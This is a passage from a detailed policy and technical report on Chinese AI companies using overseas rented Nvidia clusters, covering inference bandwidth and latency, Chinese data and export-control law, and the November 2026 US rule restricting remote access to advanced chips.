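| MiniMax-M2.5 | ordinary attention | 59.9 Gbps | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B | ordinary attention | 33.4 Gbps | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | hybrid | 8.3 Gbps | 97 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | hybrid | 4.7 Gbps | 172 |
| Moonshot's internal model | hybrid | 3.2 Gbps | 251 |
| Ring-2.5-1T | hybrid | 2.6 Gbps | 309 |

A 10-gigabit line could support about 25 chips with Moonshot's model, a tenth as many as a 100-gigabit line. For a datacentre with 10,000 chips, the researchers estimate that a hybrid model would need about 1.8 terabits per second, which they consider well within the capacity of links between datacentres. That capacity would be harder to arrange across China's border, since it equals 18 of the 100-gigabit lines in the reference case.

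The paper's case study was much smaller. It used 32 H200s to read long prompts, and 64 H20s in a second cluster to read short prompts and write all the answers. The system sent requests with more than 19,400 tokens to read, about half of the total, to the H200s. The caches used an average of 13 gigabits per second on a 100-gigabit link.

Compared with 96 H20s in one cluster, this arrangement handled 54 percent more requests and halved the average time to first token, from 4.44 to 2.22 seconds. Much of the improvement came from better chips, and at equal cost the arrangement handled only about 15 percent more requests. The researchers calculated these results from measurements of each stage and didn't report the distance between the clusters. Adding a 70-millisecond round trip would increase the average wait by about 3 percent, so the distance to Malaysia would probably remove little of the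 improvement.

Sites could also store and share caches. *An Internet for the KV Cache* (Ray, Feamster and Jiang, 2026) proposes distributing caches between datacentres much as today's networks distribute videos, and recalculating them when that is more efficient than fetching them. With Moonshot's model, fetching the cache of a 128,000-token document over an idle 10-gigabit line takes 2 seconds, while rereading the document takes 7.4 seconds.

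Processing the prompt and generating the answer at the same site is still simpler for most companies. Only the question and answer then cross the border, as a few kilobytes of text instead of hundreds of megabytes of cache. Splitting these stages between sites also doesn't keep the user's words in China, because the overseas site has to process the prompt.

### The case for serving users nearby

Cloud companies have good reason to put servers near their customers. *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025) explains that a web page or a search often takes only tens of milliseconds to process, while a message between regions can take up to 200. Serving such requests from far away would make them several times slower.

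The argument also partly holds for language models. Xia and colleagues put the typical time to first token at several hundred milliseconds when the model is nearby, so another 200 milliseconds could nearly double the wait. They recommend serving users locally whenever the local site has spare capacity.

Distance will also matter more as models get faster. Suppose a model takes half a second to produce its first token and then writes 230 tokens per second, the best speed vLLM's developers reported for a version of DeepSeek V3.2. A 1,000-token answer takes 4.8 seconds, and the 70-millisecond round trip adds 1.4 percent, over four times its share in the first example. For a one-word answer, the round trip would add 14 percent.

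Xia and colleagues found that language models are much better suited to remote serving than web pages are, because complete answers often take seconds or tens of seconds. Their system sends requests to another region when the local site is busy. In the chatbot usage records they examined, demand varied over the day by a factor of 2.9 to 33, depending on the region, but the combined demand of five regions varied by a factor of only 1.29. Buying enough chips for the combined peak cost 40.5 percent less than buying enough for each region's own peak.

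Chinese companies would gain less from sharing chips with Malaysia in this way, because users in the two countries are awake at the same hours. Europe would be better despite the longer delay, because its evening peak comes six or seven hours after China's.

### Where Chinese companies run inference

Chinese companies mostly follow the advice to stay near their users. They are increasingly using domestic chips for inference, and Alibaba and ByteDance serve overseas customers from datacentres in Southeast Asia, according to the Financial Times story in The Irish Times. Chinese companies are also expanding their access to datacentres in the Middle East.

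Latency is only one possible reason for this division. The best chips for training are abroad, while H20s and many Chinese-made chips are adequate for inference, so a company gets more from its rented chips by training on them. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad also favour running inference in China.

Much everyday use also requires little hardware. In ChinaTalk's analysis of demand, Corvino estimated that 300 million casual users in China, each using about 1,000 tokens a day, need only about 1,000 H100-equivalents. Business customers who connect their own software to Chinese models need about 50,000. Companies have little reason to send casual users' questions abroad, but a shortage of chips for businesses and agents could change that.

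DeepSeek has many users in other countries and runs inference for them on hardware in China, according to Corvino. Shantou and Shanghai's Lingang zone, which have fast connections, want to turn such services into an export industry.

The delay between Singapore and Shantou is much the same in both directions. If Chinese companies can sell answers to customers in Southeast Asia over these cables, latency alone can't prevent them from serving users in China from datacentres in that region. Foreign customers may tolerate the delay because Chinese models are cheap, while people in China can often get an equally cheap answer from a closer machine. But customers who use DeepSeek from America accept a round trip at least twice as long as in the reference case.

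## Chinese data law and industrial policy

Chinese data law, unlike latency, depends on which way data crosses the border. If DeepSeek answers a user in Singapore from a server in China, it processes foreign data and sends it back out. Rules from 2024 exempt this from the procedures for data exports, provided DeepSeek adds no personal information or important data from China. If DeepSeek answered a user in Shanghai from a server in Singapore, sending the user's question to that server would be a data export.

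### When data may leave the country

Two laws from 2021 set the framework. The Personal Information Protection Law covers information about any identifiable person, which includes a chatbot's account records and many of its conversations. A company that sends such information abroad must have a genuine need to do so. It must also assess the risks, tell people who will receive their information and why, and usually get their separate consent. For larger exports, it must follow one of three procedures: a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), a standard contract with the recipient, or certification by an approved body.

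The Data Security Law adds a category called important data, which need not concern individuals. The regulator defines it broadly as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Detailed records from a power grid could qualify. A stricter category, core data, covers the most sensitive material.

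The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024) determine which procedure a company must follow to send data abroad. They override earlier rules where the two conflict, according to Freshfields' *China introduces revised cross-border data transfer rules*. The thresholds are based on the number of people whose information the company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year.

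| Data sent abroad | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Non-sensitive information on fewer than 100,000 people | none |
| Non-sensitive information on 100,000 to 1 million people | standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 people | standard contract or certification |
| Non-sensitive information on 1 million people or more | security assessment |
| Sensitive information on 10,000 people or more | security assessment |
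| Important data, in any amount | security assessment |

Sensitive information includes health records, financial accounts and location histories. Operators of critical information infrastructure need an assessment to export any personal information, unless an exemption applies. The main exemptions cover emergencies, staff management, and contracts that require a transfer, such as a hotel booking abroad. Employees don't count towards the 100,000-person threshold, according to Inside Privacy's *China Eases Restrictions on Cross-Border Data Flows*. Free-trade zones can publish lists of restricted data and let companies there export everything else without these procedures.

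The thresholds are based on the number of people, so a company can send a lot of text about relatively few of them. For example, 100 conversations of 1,000 tokens from each of 90,000 users total 9 billion tokens, and sending them would require none of the three procedures if they contained no sensitive information. In practice, people tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, so the company would have to filter the text very thoroughly.

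Companies need an assessment to export data as "important data" only if the authorities have notified them that it is important or publicly listed it as such, which a law-firm note on JD Supra calls a "blacklist" approach. Even important data can often leave China. The regulator announced in April 2025 that it had completed 44 assessments involving important data and rejected seven of the applications. Of the 509 data items in the 44 applications, it approved 325.

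Approval can take much longer than sending the data. The official limits for the assessment total 57 working days, or about 80 calendar days: 5 working days to check that the application is complete, 7 to decide whether to accept it and 45 for the assessment itself. The regulator can extend the last stage in complex cases. For comparison, a 10-gigabit-per-second line could carry 8.6 petabytes in 80 days. The standard contract is faster, because the company can start sending data as soon as the contract takes effect and has 10 working days to file it.

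An approval lasts three years, but a company has to apply again if it changes the purpose or type of data in a way that affects security. Researchers who keep revising their data sets could find reapplying more of a nuisance than the initial wait.

Regulators have kept this structure since 2024. A regulation on network data took effect in January 2025, and detailed certification rules followed in January 2026.

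### Chatbots and leased lines

A company that offers a chatbot to the public in China must also comply with the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. They must also protect what users type and may not unlawfully pass it to others. The Measures don't explicitly require the servers to be in China, but the regulator can have non-compliant services from abroad blocked. Research and development are exempt if the company doesn't offer the result to the public in China, so a lab can train a model in Malaysia without registering it first.

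In a 2017 notice, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology banned companies from setting up or leasing cross-border lines without approval. Carriers may lease international private lines to companies, but must tell them that the lines are only for internal office use. Customers may not use the lines to run a telecoms business by connecting datacentres or business platforms in China and abroad.

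A lab that sends training data to a cluster it rents overseas probably counts as an internal user, although the notice predates this kind of work. Running a public chatbot is much riskier, because forwarding users' questions from a server in China to an overseas model over a private line, without the right telecoms licences, looks very much like what the notice forbids.

### Four jobs under the rules

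The table applies these rules to four kinds of AI work. The times are the official limits and exclude the months a company may need to prepare its application.

| Job | May the data leave China? | Main conditions | Official delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on public web text | usually | no important data; unclear rules for names in the text | none if the company downloads the text abroad |
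| Fine-tuning on a Chinese client's records | sometimes | client's agreement; procedure depends on the records | none to 57 working days or more |
| Reinforcement learning on user conversations | sometimes | separate consent; assessment for a large service | 57 working days or more |
| Answering users in China from Malaysia | possible in principle | assessment for a large service; chatbot and telecoms rules | 57 working days or more before launch |

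Public web text is the easiest case, but a strict reading of the Provisions could still require an assessment for a corpus that a company assembled in China. A large corpus contains the names of millions of people, and the Provisions do not exempt personal information that is already public. The company can largely avoid this legal question by downloading the pages abroad.

Clients' records vary much more. Temperature readings from a toy factory can probably be exported without any procedure. A hospital with 50,000 patients is far above the threshold for sensitive information, so it would need an assessment, and the regulator would ask why the data has to leave. The hospital may find the export hard to justify if the same fine-tuning could run on chips in China. Letting the Malaysian cluster remotely read records stored in China doesn't avoid the assessment, because the regulator treats access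 from abroad as an export too.

A company can often do reinforcement learning without user data, because the tasks can be mathematics or programming problems. If it wants to train on real conversations, it could anonymise them, since the law doesn't cover anonymised information. But removing account names is not enough if the text still reveals who wrote it.

Split training might offer another way round the restriction. A site in China could train its copy of the model on private records and send only parameter updates to Malaysia. The records would stay in China, but models can memorise parts of their training text, so a regulator might not accept that the updates contain no personal information.

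Answering users in China from a datacentre abroad is the hardest of the four to arrange. The exemption for transfers needed to fulfil a contract probably doesn't apply, since the company could have run the model in China. A service with a million users would therefore need a security assessment, which would delay the launch but not each answer. It is much easier for a business to send its own non-personal documents to a model in Malaysia.

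### How much work the data rules affect

Industry insiders told the Financial Times in November 2025 that Chinese technology giants are not allowed to move private data out of the country, according to the version of the article in The Irish Times. They said that customising a model on a local client's data therefore has to happen in China. The law is less strict and allows such exports on conditions. The insiders may have been describing what happens in practice, since a company gains little from a long application to export data when it can do the job at home. Some of the clients may also operate critical infrastructure. The article gives no example of a job that a company kept in China for this reason.

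Even if the insiders are right, the restriction affects only a small part of the computing. Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on a billion tokens of client records takes 6 × 10²¹ operations, one 30,000th of the number needed to pretrain it on 30 trillion tokens. 500 H100s running at 40 percent efficiency could finish the fine-tuning in about eight hours. A company can therefore pretrain the model in Malaysia, copy it to China in 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit line, and fine-tune it there.

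Chinese data law is not much of a barrier to pretraining models abroad, because most pretraining data is public. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in Southeast Asia while these laws were in force, which is hard to reconcile with the ChinaTalk reader's suggestion that data law is the bigger barrier to training abroad. The law matters more for products that improve by learning from their users. ByteDance's Doubao is one of the most widely used chatbots in China, and its conversations may be more useful to the company than another trillion tokens of web text.

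For inference, the evidence that data law has changed companies' behaviour is only circumstantial. Chinese companies mostly serve Chinese users from datacentres in China, as one would expect given the law, but they have other reasons to do so.

### Model parameters as a controlled export

In 2026 Beijing began to consider restricting overseas access to Chinese AI models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, a Reuters story from July, reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Three people familiar with the talks said they concerned limits on the most advanced models, whether closed or open. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence. The scope was undecided, and two of the sources said the limits might apply only to future models.

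On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed, in a draft, adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The July talks were probably part of the same process. Officials had started preparing the draft in the first half of the year and consulted leading companies, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster.

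The draft is milder than the July report suggested. Foreign customers could still use restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, and technology that is already public would be exempt. But the draft would cover model parameters on foreign servers. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua (2026) that deploying a restricted model abroad counts as a technology export, because the test is whether restricted technology leaves China. Deployment on a company's own overseas cloud could qualify for automatic licensing.

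A model's core technology would need a licence if the model used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top 10 on some measure of capability. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold, while four exceeded the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3. The ranking criterion is the vaguest, because the draft names no ranking body and its measures of capability include both safety and the number of calls a model receives.

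A dense trillion-parameter model trained on 30 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations and need a licence. A sparse model of the same size that uses a tenth of its parameters for each token would stay well below both numerical thresholds, although it might still rank in the top 10.

Training data can also make a model subject to control. A model trained on core data and offered as a service could not leave China, and one trained on important data would need a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, points out that this applies even if the data stays in China. The draft exempts a model if the important data is lawfully public. It also exempts a model if important data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of its training data (30 billion tokens in a corpus of 30 trillion), provided the company takes security measures, the model doesn't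 reproduce the data, and the data hasn't substantially improved core research capabilities in the field.

### What the draft would mean for rented clusters

If a company trains a model entirely in Malaysia, the finished parameters were never in China, so under the ministry's test they shouldn't count as an export. But if the company copies them to China, fine-tunes them there and sends the result back to Malaysia to serve customers, that transfer probably would count.

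The rules are less clear about training programs. Besides parameters, the controlled core technology includes source code, architecture designs, key checkpoints and methods for optimising training, so an engineer who uploads a training program from Beijing may be exporting restricted technology before the model exists. The draft also covers software for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, including tools that schedule work across different kinds of chip, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). A company that wanted to combine Huawei chips in China with Nvidia chips abroad might need such tools in both places.

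Split training would be more exposed to the draft's export restrictions than training at one site. With DiLoCo, the Chinese site sends parts of an unreleased model abroad throughout the run. In reinforcement learning, the exposure depends on which side does the training. A trainer in Malaysia would send new versions into China, which the draft doesn't restrict, while a trainer in China would export a new version to Malaysia after every step. A single licence might cover the whole run, but the ministry hasn't explained how it would handle these repeated exports.

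Ownership of the datacentre could matter too. Under the draft, Chinese companies that build and operate their own computing centres abroad would get automatic licensing, so Beijing evidently doesn't object to overseas computing as such. But the spokesperson's phrase covers a company's own cloud and similar cases where the risk is relatively controllable, so it is unclear whether a long lease from a foreign firm such as Oracle would qualify.

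Only the registration requirement has taken effect. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of the listed technologies to a foreign entity, license them for use abroad or put them under foreign control. Exports already under way on that date also need registration. A company that runs its own model on rented servers doesn't clearly fall into any of these categories. However, the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which according to ChinaTalk may refer to open-sourcing and to sharing code within a corporate group.

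Registration doesn't seem to have delayed companies much. Yuyuan Tantian, an account close to the state, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and went ahead with open releases and overseas licensing within a week. However, the account has reason to say that the system works smoothly, and a licence could take longer than a registration. Companies can avoid the licence by publishing their models' parameters. ChinaTalk notes that this gives them an incentive to release large models before the rule becomes final.

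### Pressure to use Chinese chips

Beijing has pressed companies more directly over the hardware they buy for use in China. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Two months later, Reuters reported that the authorities had ordered state-funded datacentres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed.

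Both reports relied on unnamed sources and concerned chips inside China. Neither described an order to stop renting Nvidia chips abroad. If anything, orders against installing Nvidia chips in China make overseas clusters more attractive, because companies can still use the chips in Johor.

The largest companies have begun to shift spending to domestic chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 but is considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia hardware and rentals to Chinese suppliers, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times from December 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes.

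Beijing has long wanted this, but the four people who described the plans attributed them to the new US restrictions on remote access. The companies haven't decided how much to move because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the restrictions. Chinese chipmakers also can't yet make enough chips to meet demand.

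## US export rules and the supply of overseas chips

The US licensing rule of November 2026 extends export controls from buying advanced chips to renting them. It covers every reported overseas cluster big enough to train a frontier model, whatever the network delay to China.

### Buying and renting before November 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to sell these chips to a company abroad whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The same applies if either is in Macau or in one of the other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

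The 2023 rule covered chips exported "for" such a company. BIS didn't expressly state in the rule whether that included chips sold to a Malaysian datacentre that then rented them to a Chinese customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Earlier BIS advice suggested that those chips weren't included. The agency had said that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

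The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the parameters of some models. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Chinese companies could therefore still rent advanced chips in overseas datacentres.

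This decision caused some confusion about chip sales. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for the most powerful chips into a section that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was no longer fully enforcing, so exporters asked whether they still needed a licence to sell those chips to Chinese companies abroad. BIS said that they did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, published on 31 May 2026. It added that bona fide datacentre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using their chips. The guidance did not mention renting chips.

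Meanwhile, the US had slightly loosened its rules on chip sales to China itself. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the agency reviews applications to sell certain chips there. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a limited path for lower-performance chips, with BIS reviewing applications case by case. BIS reviews other applications with a presumption of denial.

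Representative Michael Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to target the renting of overseas chips, arguing that existing controls covered only physical exports. The House passed it in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November, with about a month left before the Senate adjourned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. The bill lapses if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

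BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control remote access. It then issued a rule without those powers, and WilmerHale doubts that existing law authorises every part of the rule.

### What the November rule requires

The rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Its authors were outside the agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing it. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.)

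Under the rule, a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a foreign datacentre that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this is the case, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule applies to both training and inference. It doesn't cover datacentres inside the United States, because the chips there haven't been exported.

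The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which BIS calculates for each chip as

TPP = 2 × *m* × *b*

where *m* is the peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions, and *b* is the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 495 trillion such operations on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The next table shows how many chips exceed the threshold, using estimates from National Law Review.

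| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

A cluster at the threshold of 757 H100s would need almost 19 years to train the dense trillion-parameter model in the reference case, or nearly two years if the model were sparse and used a tenth of its parameters for each token. The four engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives had about 2,400 chips, three times the threshold if they were H100s. ByteDance's planned 36,000 Blackwell chips would be about 100 times the threshold. The threshold is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive per year without a licence.

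TPP measures speed, so renting 1,000 H100s for even one day would apparently cross the threshold. WilmerHale and Katten describe the count slightly differently. WilmerHale refers to the access that covered companies receive at a site, which suggests adding their access together, while Katten advises operators to keep a tally for each customer group.

BIS also adds up the computing power of linked datacentres, meaning those that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. A digital link is enough. Overseas sites that train one model together with a method like DiLoCo would probably count as linked, so splitting a run between them may solve a technical problem without reducing the computing power that BIS counts.

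A separate provision covers changes of use. If a datacentre buys chips for European customers and later rents more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs authorisation (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The operator is responsible even if it had no part in the original import. A licence is also needed if a customer from another country uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one.

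The only major exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as software that ranks products in an online shop. The exception doesn't cover systems that generate text, images or other new content. Katten points out that the preamble seems to contradict this exception, because it gives operators that serve recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence.

### Checking customers and shipping chips to Southeast Asia

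Before shipping chips, a seller must now find out how the datacentre checks who its clients are, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the datacentre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Sellers that ship without a licence must also tell the recipient that a later change of use could require one.

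The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. BIS considers these countries more likely than most to let chips be diverted to prohibited users. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates as a destination requiring a licence, probably because the rule also restores older requirements for other groups of countries. A licence requirement for the UAE could affect Chinese companies' plans in the Middle East.

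Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement for the five countries, although their suppliers must report shipments every month. The restriction on remote access still applies to them. Oracle can therefore install Nvidia chips in Johor without a licence, but needs one to give ByteDance or Tencent access to a large cluster of them.

### The effective date and existing contracts

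The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, when the government published it in the Federal Register, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. Global News wrongly reported on 16 November that it had taken effect immediately, while Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* gave an incorrect delay of 90 days.

Datacentres that provided covered services before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS confirmed that date in guidance on 1 December, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Chips on their way to a buyer on 19 November had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

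An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition these licences would exempt an existing service from. It is therefore unclear whether continuing to operate without a licence would itself be illegal, but few operators can do without access to new Nvidia chips.

BIS also says the 2023 requirement already covers cases where a Chinese company uses more than half of a datacentre's computing power, and it encourages companies to report their own violations. If BIS is right, some of the largest rental deals may have needed a licence from the start. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with the agency's old advice on cloud computing.

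### Effects so far

Nvidia had already tightened its own terms. In early November, the Financial Times reported that the company had told datacentre partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers. The condition applies only to future contracts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that Nvidia gave the instruction verbally and applied it worldwide. Partners must also join Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's system for tracking chips, to keep their official status.

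A 51 percent minimum keeps Chinese customers just below half of a datacentre's business, and BIS's reading of the 2023 requirement also uses half as the test. Nvidia may have chosen the figure for that reason. But the condition is much looser than the November rule, because Chinese customers could use 49 percent of a site with 36,000 B200s, or about 17,600 chips, which is more than 50 times that rule's threshold.

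The rule's first visible effect was that banks paused lending for Aolani's ByteDance chips. An Aolani spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that the company was working to remain compliant. Daniel Nishball of the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the rule to "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access", according to the same article in the Hindustan Times.

Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents the chips it trains its models on and prefers overseas providers. If it loses all overseas access, the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, a person familiar with its operations told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). The person also thought that capacity in China could not make up the shortfall, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until around the middle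 of 2027. Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, so at its usual pace K4 would come out in January 2027.

Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is also late, though the rule didn't cause the original delay. The company had planned to release it in November, and one of Reuters' sources partly blamed the delay on better safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation, which here means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation are likely to affect intermediate releases sooner, while limits on remote access would greatly affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

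US export rules may hurt developers that also train on Chinese hardware less than they hurt Moonshot and Alibaba. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that those two companies rely more heavily on overseas Nvidia chips.

This evidence is early and mostly forecasts. Existing services have until February to obtain licences, and BIS decides each application individually, so nobody yet knows how much overseas capacity Chinese companies will lose. Moonshot's estimate comes from one unnamed person and assumes the company loses all of its overseas capacity.

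The Chinese government objected immediately. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the US was applying its law outside its territory. He promised unspecified measures to protect China's interests. The commerce ministry called the rule an abuse of export controls.

### Availability, price and the risk of losing a cluster

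Large clusters were hard to rent even before the rule, as Moonshot found when it trained Kimi K3. Industry insiders told The Wall Street Journal that it would now be difficult to find a cluster big enough to train a new model.

There is no public price list for clusters of this size. The best available guide is Tencent's lease from Oracle, at an estimated $1.60 per chip per hour. On the same assumptions as before, the dense reference model takes about 125 million H100-hours to train, so at that price the final run would cost around $200 million. The sparse version would cost about $20 million.

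Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for access to Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026), a Russian summary of the Reuters story. At Tencent's price, that sum would have bought about 94 million H100-hours, three quarters of what the dense model needs and more than seven times what the sparse one needs.

The number of chips available at the same time can be a bigger obstacle than the price per hour. Training in 90 days takes about 58,000 H100s for the dense model and 5,800 for the sparse one. The length of the contract also matters. Suppose a Blackwell chip costs $4 an hour, or 2.5 times Tencent's price, and the operator requires a five-year lease like Tencent's. Renting 36,000 of them would commit the customer to $6.3 billion, although the 58-day run for the dense model uses only $200 million worth of chip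 time. ByteDance can fill the rest of the lease with other work, but a start-up may not be able to.

Labs now face a serious risk of losing access in the middle of a training run. A lab that begins a 58-day run at an existing site after 21 December will still be training on 17 February, when the operator may have to stop serving it. Labs already faced some risk of this in June 2025, when Nvidia put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based provider with Chinese customers, on its "no sell" list because of suspicions about smuggling.

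New contracts will probably make it easier for operators to cut off a customer. Katten recommends clauses that ban prohibited use and give the operator the right to audit, suspend or terminate the service. It also advises lenders to expand the list of events that put a borrower in default, which would give an operator with loans a strong reason to end a doubtful lease early.

A lab that loses access to overseas chips during a training run can keep its progress if it has regularly copied its checkpoints to China over a private line. It would still have to find other chips to finish the run. If ByteDance lost 36,000 Blackwell chips on day 30 of a 58-day run, finishing it on 10,000 H100-equivalents in China would take about eight months. If it switched to Huawei chips, it would also have to adapt its training software.

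### The argument over renting

Nvidia argues that American companies benefit when the world's datacentres use American chips. It told AFP that if clouds abroad rely on foreign chips instead, foreign companies will also build the models and applications that run on them. Critics of the export controls, including Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang, also think China should stay dependent on American technology rather than develop its own chips beyond US control.

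Renting also gives Washington some visibility and leverage. Analysts can watch a campus in Johor grow on satellite images, and its operator knows who is paying and how many chips they use. If relations worsen, the US can press the operator to stop the service, as it is doing now, but it has no such option for chips that a Chinese company owns and keeps in China. From this point of view, a million H100-equivalents abroad are safer for the US than the same number in China.

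But before November, the US government wasn't making full use of that visibility. Sellers had no clear duty to ask who rented their customers' machines. Epoch AI, which tracks the Nusajaya campus closely, still lists the owner of the chips there as unknown. Investigators also suspect that Megaspeed, which rented computing power to Chinese companies, diverted some of its chips to China. If it did, its rental business helped hide the smuggling.

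Supporters of the rule mainly worry about what Chinese companies can do with the chips. BIS argues that models trained or run on them could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and that a model trained in Malaysia is just as dangerous as one trained in China. BIS also considers the rule a logical extension of the ban on sales, since a Chinese lab gains much the same capability from renting a chip as from owning it.

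They also doubt that renting would keep China dependent for long. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, told The Wall Street Journal that China's leaders had already decided to build or steal the technology. If he is right, access to American chips helps Chinese labs now but does little to slow Huawei.

Recent evidence partly supports both sides. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began shifting spending from Nvidia to Chinese suppliers after the rule, as its critics predicted. But Huawei planned to make only about 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, far fewer than its customers want, and US controls on chipmaking equipment limit how fast it can expand. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, told The Wall Street Journal that the pressure could speed up China's efforts but was unlikely to produce immediate progress.

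The rule is therefore likely to hurt Chinese labs most in the next year or two, while any boost to Huawei would come later. Someone who expects the most important AI advances within those two years has good reason to support it. Over a decade, the risk that the rule creates a stronger competitor to Nvidia matters more.

BIS could keep some leverage by licensing certain rentals on condition that operators report who uses the chips and for what. Its decisions on existing services will show whether it wants to supervise the rental business or end it.
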